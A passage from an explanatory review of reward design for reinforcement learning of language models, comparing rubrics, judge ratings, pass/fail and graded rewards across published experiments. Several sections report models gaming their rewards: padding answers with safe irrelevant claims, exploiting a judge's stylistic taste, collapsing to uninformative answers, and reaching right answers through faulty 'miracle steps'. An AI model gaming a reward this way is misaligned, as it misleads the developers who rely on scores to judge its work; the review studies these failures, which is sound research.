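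Discarding groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, as Mistral does, can't create a signal for an unsolved problem, and Qu and colleagues point out that it removes those problems from training altogether. They also tried rewarding more varied word choice and training directly for pass@k. Neither made more of the hard problems solvable, because methods that favour rare successes still need at least one success to work.

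Some methods that sound like partial credit also fail when the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters that never managed to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that rewards at least one success among several attempts, and two methods that give credit to individual steps. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, although all four worked on a smaller network where the model started at about 20%.

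The step-based methods failed because they credit a step according to how much it changes the chance of success. To estimate that chance, they sample several continuations from before and after the step. If every continuation fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit. *RewardFlow* (2026) spreads credit backwards from successful attempts through a map of the situations the model has visited, so it also gives no credit if every attempt in the group fails.

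Prakash and Buvanesh also tried one of these methods with stronger models writing the continuations. About half or more of the steps received credit, but the policy still learned nothing and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the stronger models were too unlike the policy for their estimates to guide it. Pass rates and rubrics differ from these methods because they can score a failed answer without needing a successful one. The experiments didn't include a reward of that kind, such as the share of the path that was correct, so the negative result doesn't apply to them.

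Adding easier examples did work. When half of the training set was networks with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with the binary reward unchanged. Networks with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Networks with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer directly. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one.

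Qu and colleagues found that adding easier mathematics problems to training limited their model's progress on hard ones. They combined 256 problems that the model had failed in 128 attempts with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but its performance levelled off at a lower level. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns reward while hindering progress on those where it earns none. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning of the hard one far more than a closely related one did.

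The two findings are compatible if easy tasks help only when they teach something the hard tasks need. Networks of different sizes require the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have nothing in common. Sun and colleagues saw this effect in Manufactoria when they replaced the warm-up with easier problem families. After practice on REGEX, where the program looks for patterns in the tape, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After practice on COMPR, where the program reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold, the success rate on HAS stayed low, although the two practice families were about equally difficult.

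Giving the model hints removes the need to find a related task. Qu and colleagues give the model the opening of a written solution and let it finish the problem. They use the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. Half the training prompts include these hints, and the other half are the same problems without them. Models trained this way solved more of the hard problems without hints than models trained on any mixture of hard and easy problems, and first-attempt accuracy on competition benchmarks rose from 48% to as much as 58%. Unlike a pass-rate reward, the method requires a solution to every hard problem.

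*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also starts from expert solutions but combines them with the model's own reasoning to make training examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates problems that the model has failed 64 times, after finding that training on the original problems produced little or no improvement.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, returned to the star-shaped networks with a method that uses written feedback. A second language model reads failed attempts, along with comments on where each path went wrong, and rewrites the prompt's instructions. With the improved prompts, the model solved only a few problems, but that was enough to get reinforcement learning started. Reward began to rise around step 50, compared with about step 250 for reinforcement learning alone. The feedback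 contains much the same information as partial credit would, but because it is in words, it can identify the mistake instead of only lowering the score.

### Whether partial success leads anywhere

In all these experiments, extra signal helped only when it moved the policy towards answers from which it could reach full success. HAS and PREPEND used the same game, model and pass-rate reward, but programs that passed more tests led to programs that passed them all only in HAS. The AIME milestones led the ordinary model to 117 because each one was a step in a working solution, but the suppressed model followed the same path and stopped one step short.

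When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from a hint without restating or revisiting any of it, the model did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them. They argue that reworking the hint teaches the model to reach the same point unaided. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), which studied older forms of reinforcement learning, found that adding more frequent rewards to a task could lower the success rate.

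The researchers in these experiments had no reliable way to predict whether partial successes would lead to full ones. Sun and colleagues say only that it depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the problem family. The average reward during training is a poor guide because it rose in both the successful and the failed experiments. A developer has to track the share of fully correct answers separately. If that share is still zero when the partial credit levels off, more training on either reward is unlikely to help.

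## Experiments comparing rubrics with a judge's overall score

When no program can check an answer, the simplest reward is a judge model's overall rating. Experiments that compare this rating with a rubric test whether a judge gives a better training signal when it has a list of what a good answer to that prompt should contain. They don't test whether partial credit helps, because the overall rating already gives partial credit.

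### Medical and scientific questions

Gunjal and colleagues ran this comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 20,000 scientific prompts. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rollouts.

The researchers compared five ways of scoring an answer. In the first, the judge rated the answer from 1 to 10 without other guidance. In the second, it rated the answer against a reference answer. In the third, it checked each item of a rubric written for the prompt, and the reward was the weighted sum. In the fourth, it read the whole rubric and then gave one rating. The fifth used the same four criteria for every prompt: that the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice.

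Having the judge read the rubric and then give a single rating worked best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, this beat the plain rating by up to a relative 31%. It also did better than the weighted sum, and slightly better than the rating against a reference answer. The four generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic criteria missing what each prompt requires and how answers to it usually fail.

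The most successful reward in this experiment was therefore still an overall score, given by a better-informed judge. Adding up points item by item brought no extra benefit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, too, an overall score did less damage than a weighted sum of the same items.

Models trained on the scientific prompts were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Those trained with the rubric-informed rating scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than those trained with the plain rating. Models of this size typically answer about a third of the questions correctly, so a 7% gain amounts to two or three percentage points, or about five questions. Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten evaluations with the answer options in different orders, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training.

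### How much the reference answer contributes

The rubrics in the main runs had an advantage over the plain rating that had nothing to do with their format. The models that wrote them had seen a reference answer. To separate the two effects, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | Use of a reference answer | HealthBench score |
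|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | None | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference | The judge sees it | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | None | 32.0% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | The rubric's writer sees it | 35.9% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | Experts write the criteria | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, almost two thirds of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. A rubric written without a reference raised it by 8.1 points. If the two effects were independent, combining them would have added almost 16 points instead of 12. They seem to overlap because the judge can learn from both what an answer to this prompt should contain.

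The relevant gain from rubrics is 4.2 points (31.7% to 35.9%) for a developer who already has reference answers to convert, and 8.1 points (23.9% to 32.0%) for one who has none. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest prompt-specific rubric significantly surpassed the rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

Differences of about a point mean little here, because apparently the same recipe, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human-written ones is therefore unconvincing. Limiting the rubrics to essential items gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full list, while removing the category labels gave 38.8%.

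The choice of model to write the rubrics had a fairly small effect. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the policy, led to 31.9%, eight points above the plain rating. Qwen-7B-Instruct probably knew little medicine that GPT-4o-mini didn't, so most of this gain must come from having the judge consider specific points. But HealthBench also awards marks for specific points, which makes it a favourable test for such training.

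Reference answers helped much more when used for grading than as text to imitate. A model trained to imitate experts' answers scored only 20.4%, lower even than one trained with the plain rating.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds rubrics from evidence that a model finds by searching, instead of taking specific knowledge from a reference answer. In one variant, the model under training writes its own rubrics. Models with 8 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat those trained on the benchmarks' own rubrics, using only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. But training became unstable when the cycle of writing rubrics and training on them went on too long.

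### The same judge with and without a list

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares a checklist with an overall score on everyday requests that had no expert-written reference answer. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, they generated several answers of varying quality and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct list the ways an answer could fail. These became a checklist of yes/no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100.

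The same 72-billion-parameter model then scored two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 25 times on each item, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, they gave its result the same weight as the judge's score. They kept the 40% of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item.

Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO uses the scores only to decide which answer is better, so the experiment tests whether a checklist ranks pairs more usefully. It does not test whether finer partial credit helps GRPO.

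The main baseline was the same judge giving an overall score without a checklist, with almost the same instructions and 25 samples. Another baseline was Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained to predict preferences.

| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
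| Judge's overall score | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 55.1% | 44.8% |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers obey stated constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Training with the checklist as the reward gave better results on all five than training with the judge's overall score, including on the two that don't score answers against a list. This is some of the best evidence that checklist rewards improve more than a model's performance on checklists.

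The paper's title overstates these results, since Skywork did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. The checklist's advantage over Skywork was in following explicit constraints. On IFEval, the checklist improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points under lenient marking but only 0.1 under strict marking.

The programs account for only part of the checklist's lead over the plain judge. Without them, the model met all the constraints in 73.8% of FollowBench cases, 3.5 points more than with the judge's overall score. The way the checklist was written also mattered. Checklists extracted directly from the instructions reached 72.8% on FollowBench, compared with 75.3% for checklists written by looking at possible failures.

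In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist that covered whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, the same judge gave the first 95.2 and the second 0.

There is also a statistical reason to split a judgment into parts. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the judge makes an independent random error on each criterion, with variance τ². The error variance of the weighted average is then

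τ² × (w₁² + … + w_k²) / (w₁ + … + w_k)²

With k equal weights, this is τ²/k. For the six weights in the chest-pain rubric, it is 0.20τ², about the same as with five equal weights. But errors that affect every criterion, such as a preference for confident answers, don't average out.

Averaging can't explain the whole advantage of checklists. The plain judge in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also averaged 25 ratings and still did worse than the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues did not find the weighted sum better than the single rating, as they should have if averaging over criteria were the main benefit.

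Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly. They used OpenAI's o3 to make a worse version of each of 3,027 clinician-approved medical answers, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less but still worked better than a plain rating.

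This test probably makes the rubrics look better than they are. Checklists are good at catching missing details, and the reference-based rubrics may have been derived from the same approved answers that the judge was supposed to prefer.

The benefit for small judges was less consistent in training. In another set of runs with medical prompts, adding a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points for no obvious reason.

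In the checklist experiment, scoring the pairs with 25 samples per item took 92 hours on eight GPUs, while training the model took about three hours. Using five samples cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although results on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Tests that resemble the training reward

A model trained to cover the points on a list should do well on a test that counts such points, even if its answers aren't otherwise better. Using the same judge for training and testing makes the problem worse, because the model may have learned what that judge tends to score highly. This circularity affects the HealthBench results of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing.

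Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory provide a clearer example. They had a model turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. They then used GRPO, with 32 rollouts per question, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer without seeing the documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the rubric and the source passage.

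| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions with rubrics, same judge | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |

The model's score on new rubrics rose by almost 46 points, far more than its score on any test with an answer key. Supervised training on question–answer pairs from the same documents raised the rubric score only to 41.8%, so reinforcement learning clearly taught the model to satisfy this kind of rubric. How much the answers improved in other ways is much less clear.

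The GPQA gains of 8 to 9 points may be less impressive than they look. The questions have four options, and the untrained model started at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Some of the gain could come from learning to give answers in a form the scoring program can read. Bhattarai and colleagues reported a single training run and did not include a plain rating for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the rubric format contributed.

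The software framework *Autorubric* (2026) includes a smaller trial with a similar weakness. Training on expert-written criteria raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts, but the researchers had used the same prompts to decide which version of the model to keep. This tends to favour a version that scored well on those prompts by chance. The answers also became 33% shorter, which suggests that the higher score did not come from padding.

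In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University tried to make rubrics work across a much wider range of writing and conversation. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, and used them to train Rubicon-preview, a version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, on just over 5,000 examples. Its average score on open-ended benchmarks, especially in the humanities, rose by 5.2 percentage points, which put it 2.4 points ahead of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The rubrics also made its style less formulaic.

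These headline figures compare Rubicon with its starting point and with another company's model, not with the same model trained on a plain rating. Rubicon also did less well in an outside evaluation. *RubricHub* (2026), a project that generates rubrics automatically, tested Rubicon-preview on nine measures of medicine, instruction following, writing, science and chat. DeepSeek V3.1, a later version of the other company's model, beat it on eight of the nine. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard V2, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 62.4 and Rubicon-preview scored 45.0.

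RubricHub's 14-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2 to 74.4 on that benchmark after two stages of training with rubrics. But it started as a base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so many kinds of training would have produced a large gain.

### Research plans judged by experts

Human judgment can avoid this circularity. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research projects and then asked specialists which plans they preferred. The team, mostly at Meta, used one language model to extract a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution from each published paper. A second model filtered the results and cut each rubric to ten items. The machine-learning part of the dataset had 6,872 training goals.

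The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a frozen copy graded the plans using the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader looked for violations of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or wasted effort. An item earned credit only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of them. The reward was the share of items that earned credit, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit after early training runs produced much longer plans.

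Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, and the average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for two. These results are strong evidence that rubric training can improve answers in ways people care about.

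The detailed ratings were mixed:

| Question put to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The plans met more of the rubrics' requirements but became harder to carry out, partly because of the grader. During training, it gave the plans increasingly high marks for keeping cost and effort low, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge not used in training, gave them increasingly low ones. The two judges' overall rubric scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

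They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with parts of the reward removed, and had Claude score the results. The model satisfied 29.7% of rubric items when trained with the full method, 20.9% with only the seven general guidelines, and 19.8% with only the goal-specific items. The guidelines-only reward was the closest they came to a plain rating, and its lower score agrees with the failure of generic criteria in medicine, though the scoring again used the goal-specific rubrics.

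Withholding the reference solution from the grader made much less difference. In a shorter run with a weaker grader, the trained model scored 21.7% with the reference and 20.0% without it, up from 12.0% before training. The rubric already contained the requirements drawn from the paper, so the reference added less. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions reduced its score to 3.4%, even though the solutions scored 24.1%.

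### Rubrics alongside an answer key

Some researchers use rubrics even where a program can check the final answer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on about 10,000 questions in physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. OpenAI's o3 wrote a full solution to each question and then a rubric. The rubric's factual criteria covered the final answer and intermediate results, and its process criteria covered the reasoning. An answer that met every factual criterion earned full marks whatever method it used. Otherwise, its reward was the weighted share of criteria it met, counting both kinds.

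They compared this reward with a pass/fail check of the final answer and with a judge's overall rating against the reference solution. All the runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. The figures are averages over 12 tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they don't depend on rubrics:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.8% | 44.6% |
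| Pass/fail | 42.9% | 52.3% |
| Overall rating against a reference | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Rubric | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| Rubric plus rewritten answers | 45.5% | 55.8% |

One judge compared answers directly with a reference, while the other checked them against criteria that o3 had written from that reference. The smaller model scored 0.2 points higher with the rubric than with the overall rating, and the larger model scored 1.0 point higher. These differences are small, especially since Bi and colleagues report the best of several saved versions for each method. Leaving out the process criteria lowered the larger model's score by only 0.2 points.

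The method in the last row changes the eighth rollout as well as the reward. When none of the first seven rollouts meets every criterion, the policy receives its best answer and the criteria that answer failed, then writes an improved version, which training uses as the eighth rollout. This revision step accounts for 2.1 of the full method's 3.5-point lead over pass/fail in the larger model, so the rubric was more useful as written feedback than as partial credit.

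*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also uses rubrics for more than scoring. It groups their criteria by underlying ability and focuses training more on weak abilities. On scientific questions, it reports gains of up to 7.60 points over methods that ignore this structure and up to 7.43 over the untrained model. If both figures come from the same test, the competing method made the model slightly worse and would be a weak baseline.

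Counting correct final answers can't show whether a rubric improved the reasoning behind them. To examine that reasoning, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected solutions in which a model trained on a pass/fail reward had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one kind of error, the method works only by coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, which they call a miracle step, the correct result appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

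The model may produce some of these steps because it remembers the answer, and a pass/fail reward reinforces a remembered answer as strongly as a derived one. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems. The rubrics targeted these errors but allowed any valid method. They then trained a smaller judge to reproduce Gemini's marks, which ranged from 0 to 10. As in the best medical runs, the reward was a single mark from a judge given the rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on this reward and, for comparison, on a pass/fail reward.

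On the AIME 2024 competition, at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, according to Gemini, for 26.7% of problems with the pass/fail reward and 62.6% with the rubric. Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, possibly because the model wrote out more of its reasoning.

Gemini both supplied the training marks and checked the results, so this evaluation is partly circular too. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human experts' and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Training with the rubric also raised ordinary pass@1024, which is scored using only the answer key, from 57.9% to 83.9%. This gain is weaker support than it appears, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about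 64% of the time.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the rubric's effect. The model in the pass/fail run learned only from final answers, while the model in the other run learned indirectly from Gemini's assessments of whole solutions. Those assessments might have worked just as well without a rubric, but Mang and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive. The judge was also unreliable even with the rubric. Among correct answers that received full marks, 17.6% rested on faulty reasoning.

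## Experiments comparing pass/fail and graded scores on judged tasks

A developer can also score a judged task pass/fail, by requiring an answer to meet every criterion or by asking the judge one yes/no question about the whole answer. Most experiments that compare pass/fail with graded scores also change something else that could explain the result.

### Requiring every instruction

The most direct comparison concerns requests that contain many separate instructions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a request about hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them by duration, and putting each trail name in bold, italics and underlining. One answer met six criteria but only used bold for the names. It would get 0.86 if the reward is the fraction of criteria met, and 0 if all seven are required.

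The team, mostly at Meta, trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick with each of these rewards and with a hybrid that averages the two. During training, a fine-tuned copy of Maverick judged answers against the criteria. The test has 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, and an answer passes only if OpenAI's o3-mini judges that it meets every criterion.

| Training reward | Single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
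|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All criteria required | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Hybrid | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The all-or-nothing reward finished 4.5 points ahead of the fractional reward. The other details are less reliable. He and colleagues give the hybrid's average as 55.7%, which would put it between the other two, but its three category scores average 52.8%. Since 55.7% is also its score on single requests, one of the two figures is probably a copying error. The fractional reward's first two scores may also be in the wrong order, because every other model they tested did better on single requests than on earlier turns, though swapping them wouldn't change the average.

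The test also favours the all-or-nothing reward, because it gives no credit for a nearly complete answer. A model trained on the fraction of criteria met might meet more criteria in total while completing fewer whole requests, but we can't tell from the published scores whether this happened. He and colleagues acknowledge that the all-or-nothing reward matches the way they test. This is arguably the right test for instructions, because someone who asks for a particular format usually wants all of it. Each rubric also contained two criteria added to discourage gaming, and failing one of them removed the whole reward under the all-or-nothing scheme but only a small share of it under the fractional scheme.

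A judge's mistakes on individual criteria can affect the all-or-nothing reward more than the fraction, contrary to the paper's suggestion that such mistakes may make the fraction noisier. If a judge wrongly rejects each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect answer to a request with seven criteria loses its entire all-or-nothing reward 30% of the time, while its fractional reward falls by only 0.05 on average.

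A better explanation may be which improvements each reward encourages. Suppose an answer meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. With n criteria, raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1/n to the average fractional reward. The average all-or-nothing reward is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

and raising pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × P/pᵢ. This is a special case of a formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Dividing by pᵢ means that the criterion the model meets least often is worth the most. For example, with two criteria at 0.9 and 0.3, improving the weaker one by 0.1 adds 0.09 and improving the stronger one adds 0.03. The fractional reward gives 0.05 for either, so the model has no reason to work on the harder one.

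This advantage disappears if the model rarely meets all the criteria. If an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of seven criteria independently, it meets all seven 48% of the time, which is close to Maverick's score before training. If the chance is 50%, it meets all seven less than 1% of the time, and about 94% of groups of eight answers would give no training signal.

The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that partial credit itself isn't the problem. A judge's graded rating of the whole rubric improved appropriateness over the weighted sum as much as a single all-or-nothing item did, with slightly better coverage (34.9 against 33.5). He and colleagues didn't test an overall rating, so their result may also count against adding up criteria rather than against partial credit in general.

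*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the weighted sum scored higher than all-or-nothing groups on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions that rewards broad coverage. The scores were 62.9 and 61.1 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 65.8 and 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### One contradiction or none

A judge scoring factual accuracy can likewise measure how much of an answer is true or reject any answer that contains an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took real user requests that call for facts and collected up to ten web pages for each.

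For the yes/no reward, a larger Qwen model checked the answer against relevant passages from those pages. It gave 0 if anything in the answer contradicted them and 1 otherwise, so it did not penalize omissions. The continuous reward was VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and measures the share that the passages support.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Continuous reward | Yes/no reward |
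|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Average of ten tests of other abilities | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Both rewards reduced errors, but the continuous reward lowered the quality of the model's chat answers much more than the yes/no reward did. It did better only on following instructions. The accuracy gap was larger for the smaller model, which made 46.9% incorrect claims after training with the continuous reward and 37.7% with the yes/no reward. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with the continuous reward and rose to 43.0 with the yes/no reward.

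The yes/no reward also shortened answers. In biographies, the larger model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly removed incorrect claims. On AlpacaEval, its answers were shorter but won about as often as before.

The continuous reward is easier to raise without correcting errors. If the passages support six of an answer's ten claims, it scores 0.6, and adding ten safe but pointless claims raises this to 0.8. The yes/no reward stays at 0 if one of the original claims contradicts the evidence. Chen and colleagues saw their VeriScore-trained models drift towards true but irrelevant statements and vague generalities. The yes/no reward can favour uninformative answers, since an answer that says almost nothing contains no contradictions. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy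 trained on this reward learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

The two rewards differ in more than partial credit. One looks for contradictions in the whole answer, while the other looks for support claim by claim. Chen and colleagues tried three variants to separate these differences:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a pass mark of 0.5 still harmed other abilities.
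- Counting the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of the share it supported, led to accurate but less relevant answers.
- Having the same judge look for contradictions but give a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the judge's taste in style.

The last variant is the closest to a fair test, and its result favours the yes/no reward. The scale mostly recorded how confident the judge was that the answer contained an error, so a model could score higher by sounding more reliable without correcting any facts. The pass-mark variant shows that limiting the reward to two possible scores isn't enough. An answer with several unsupported claims can still pass at a mark of 0.5, whereas a single contradiction is enough to fail under the main yes/no reward.

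Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the yes/no runs, because more training would have damaged other abilities further. The shorter training may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but not why the continuous reward did more harm in half as many steps.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

"I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, so it is a natural candidate for partial credit. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average score, even when p is only 1%.

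Now let a wrong answer cost λ points, while "I don't know" still earns 0. A guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Partial credit can set the same thresholds without negative scores. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. GRPO treats this scheme and the penalty of 3 identically, because their scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

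GRPO can apply such a threshold without asking the model how confident it is. Take a group of eight rollouts in which one answer is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The advantages depend on the scores as follows:

| Scores for right, "I don't know" and wrong | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1, 0, −1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
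| 1, 1, 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With the ordinary pass/fail scores in the first row, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, training encourages "I don't know" because only one of the seven attempted answers was right, far below the 50% threshold. If five had been right and two wrong, "I don't know" would have scored below the group's average, and training would have discouraged it.

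Chen and colleagues used the scores in the last row. "I don't know" contradicts no evidence, so it passes their yes/no check and gets the same score as a right answer. This check is at the extreme end of the scale, where the threshold is 100%. A model that refused every question would get the full score. The model doesn't end up doing this because training doesn't favour a refusal over a right answer, and the penalty for drift discourages unnecessary changes to its behaviour.

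They tested the larger model on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and on the difficult science questions in GPQA. The prompt told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. Their published rates imply these results:

| Test | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | After training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | Before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
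| GPQA | After training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On GPQA, it gave about five fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The model still had the knowledge. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

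The experiment shows that a reward can teach a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. It doesn't show that a developer can choose the confidence level below which the model declines, because Chen and colleagues didn't train with an intermediate penalty. The starting model must output "I don't know" at least occasionally, or the reward has nothing to reinforce.

### Yes/no labels with a graded reward

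Yes/no decisions can also be used in the data that trains the judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLBFF*, an NVIDIA project, with a method they call binary flexible feedback. They argue that people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, but agree more easily on whether an answer is, for example, concise.

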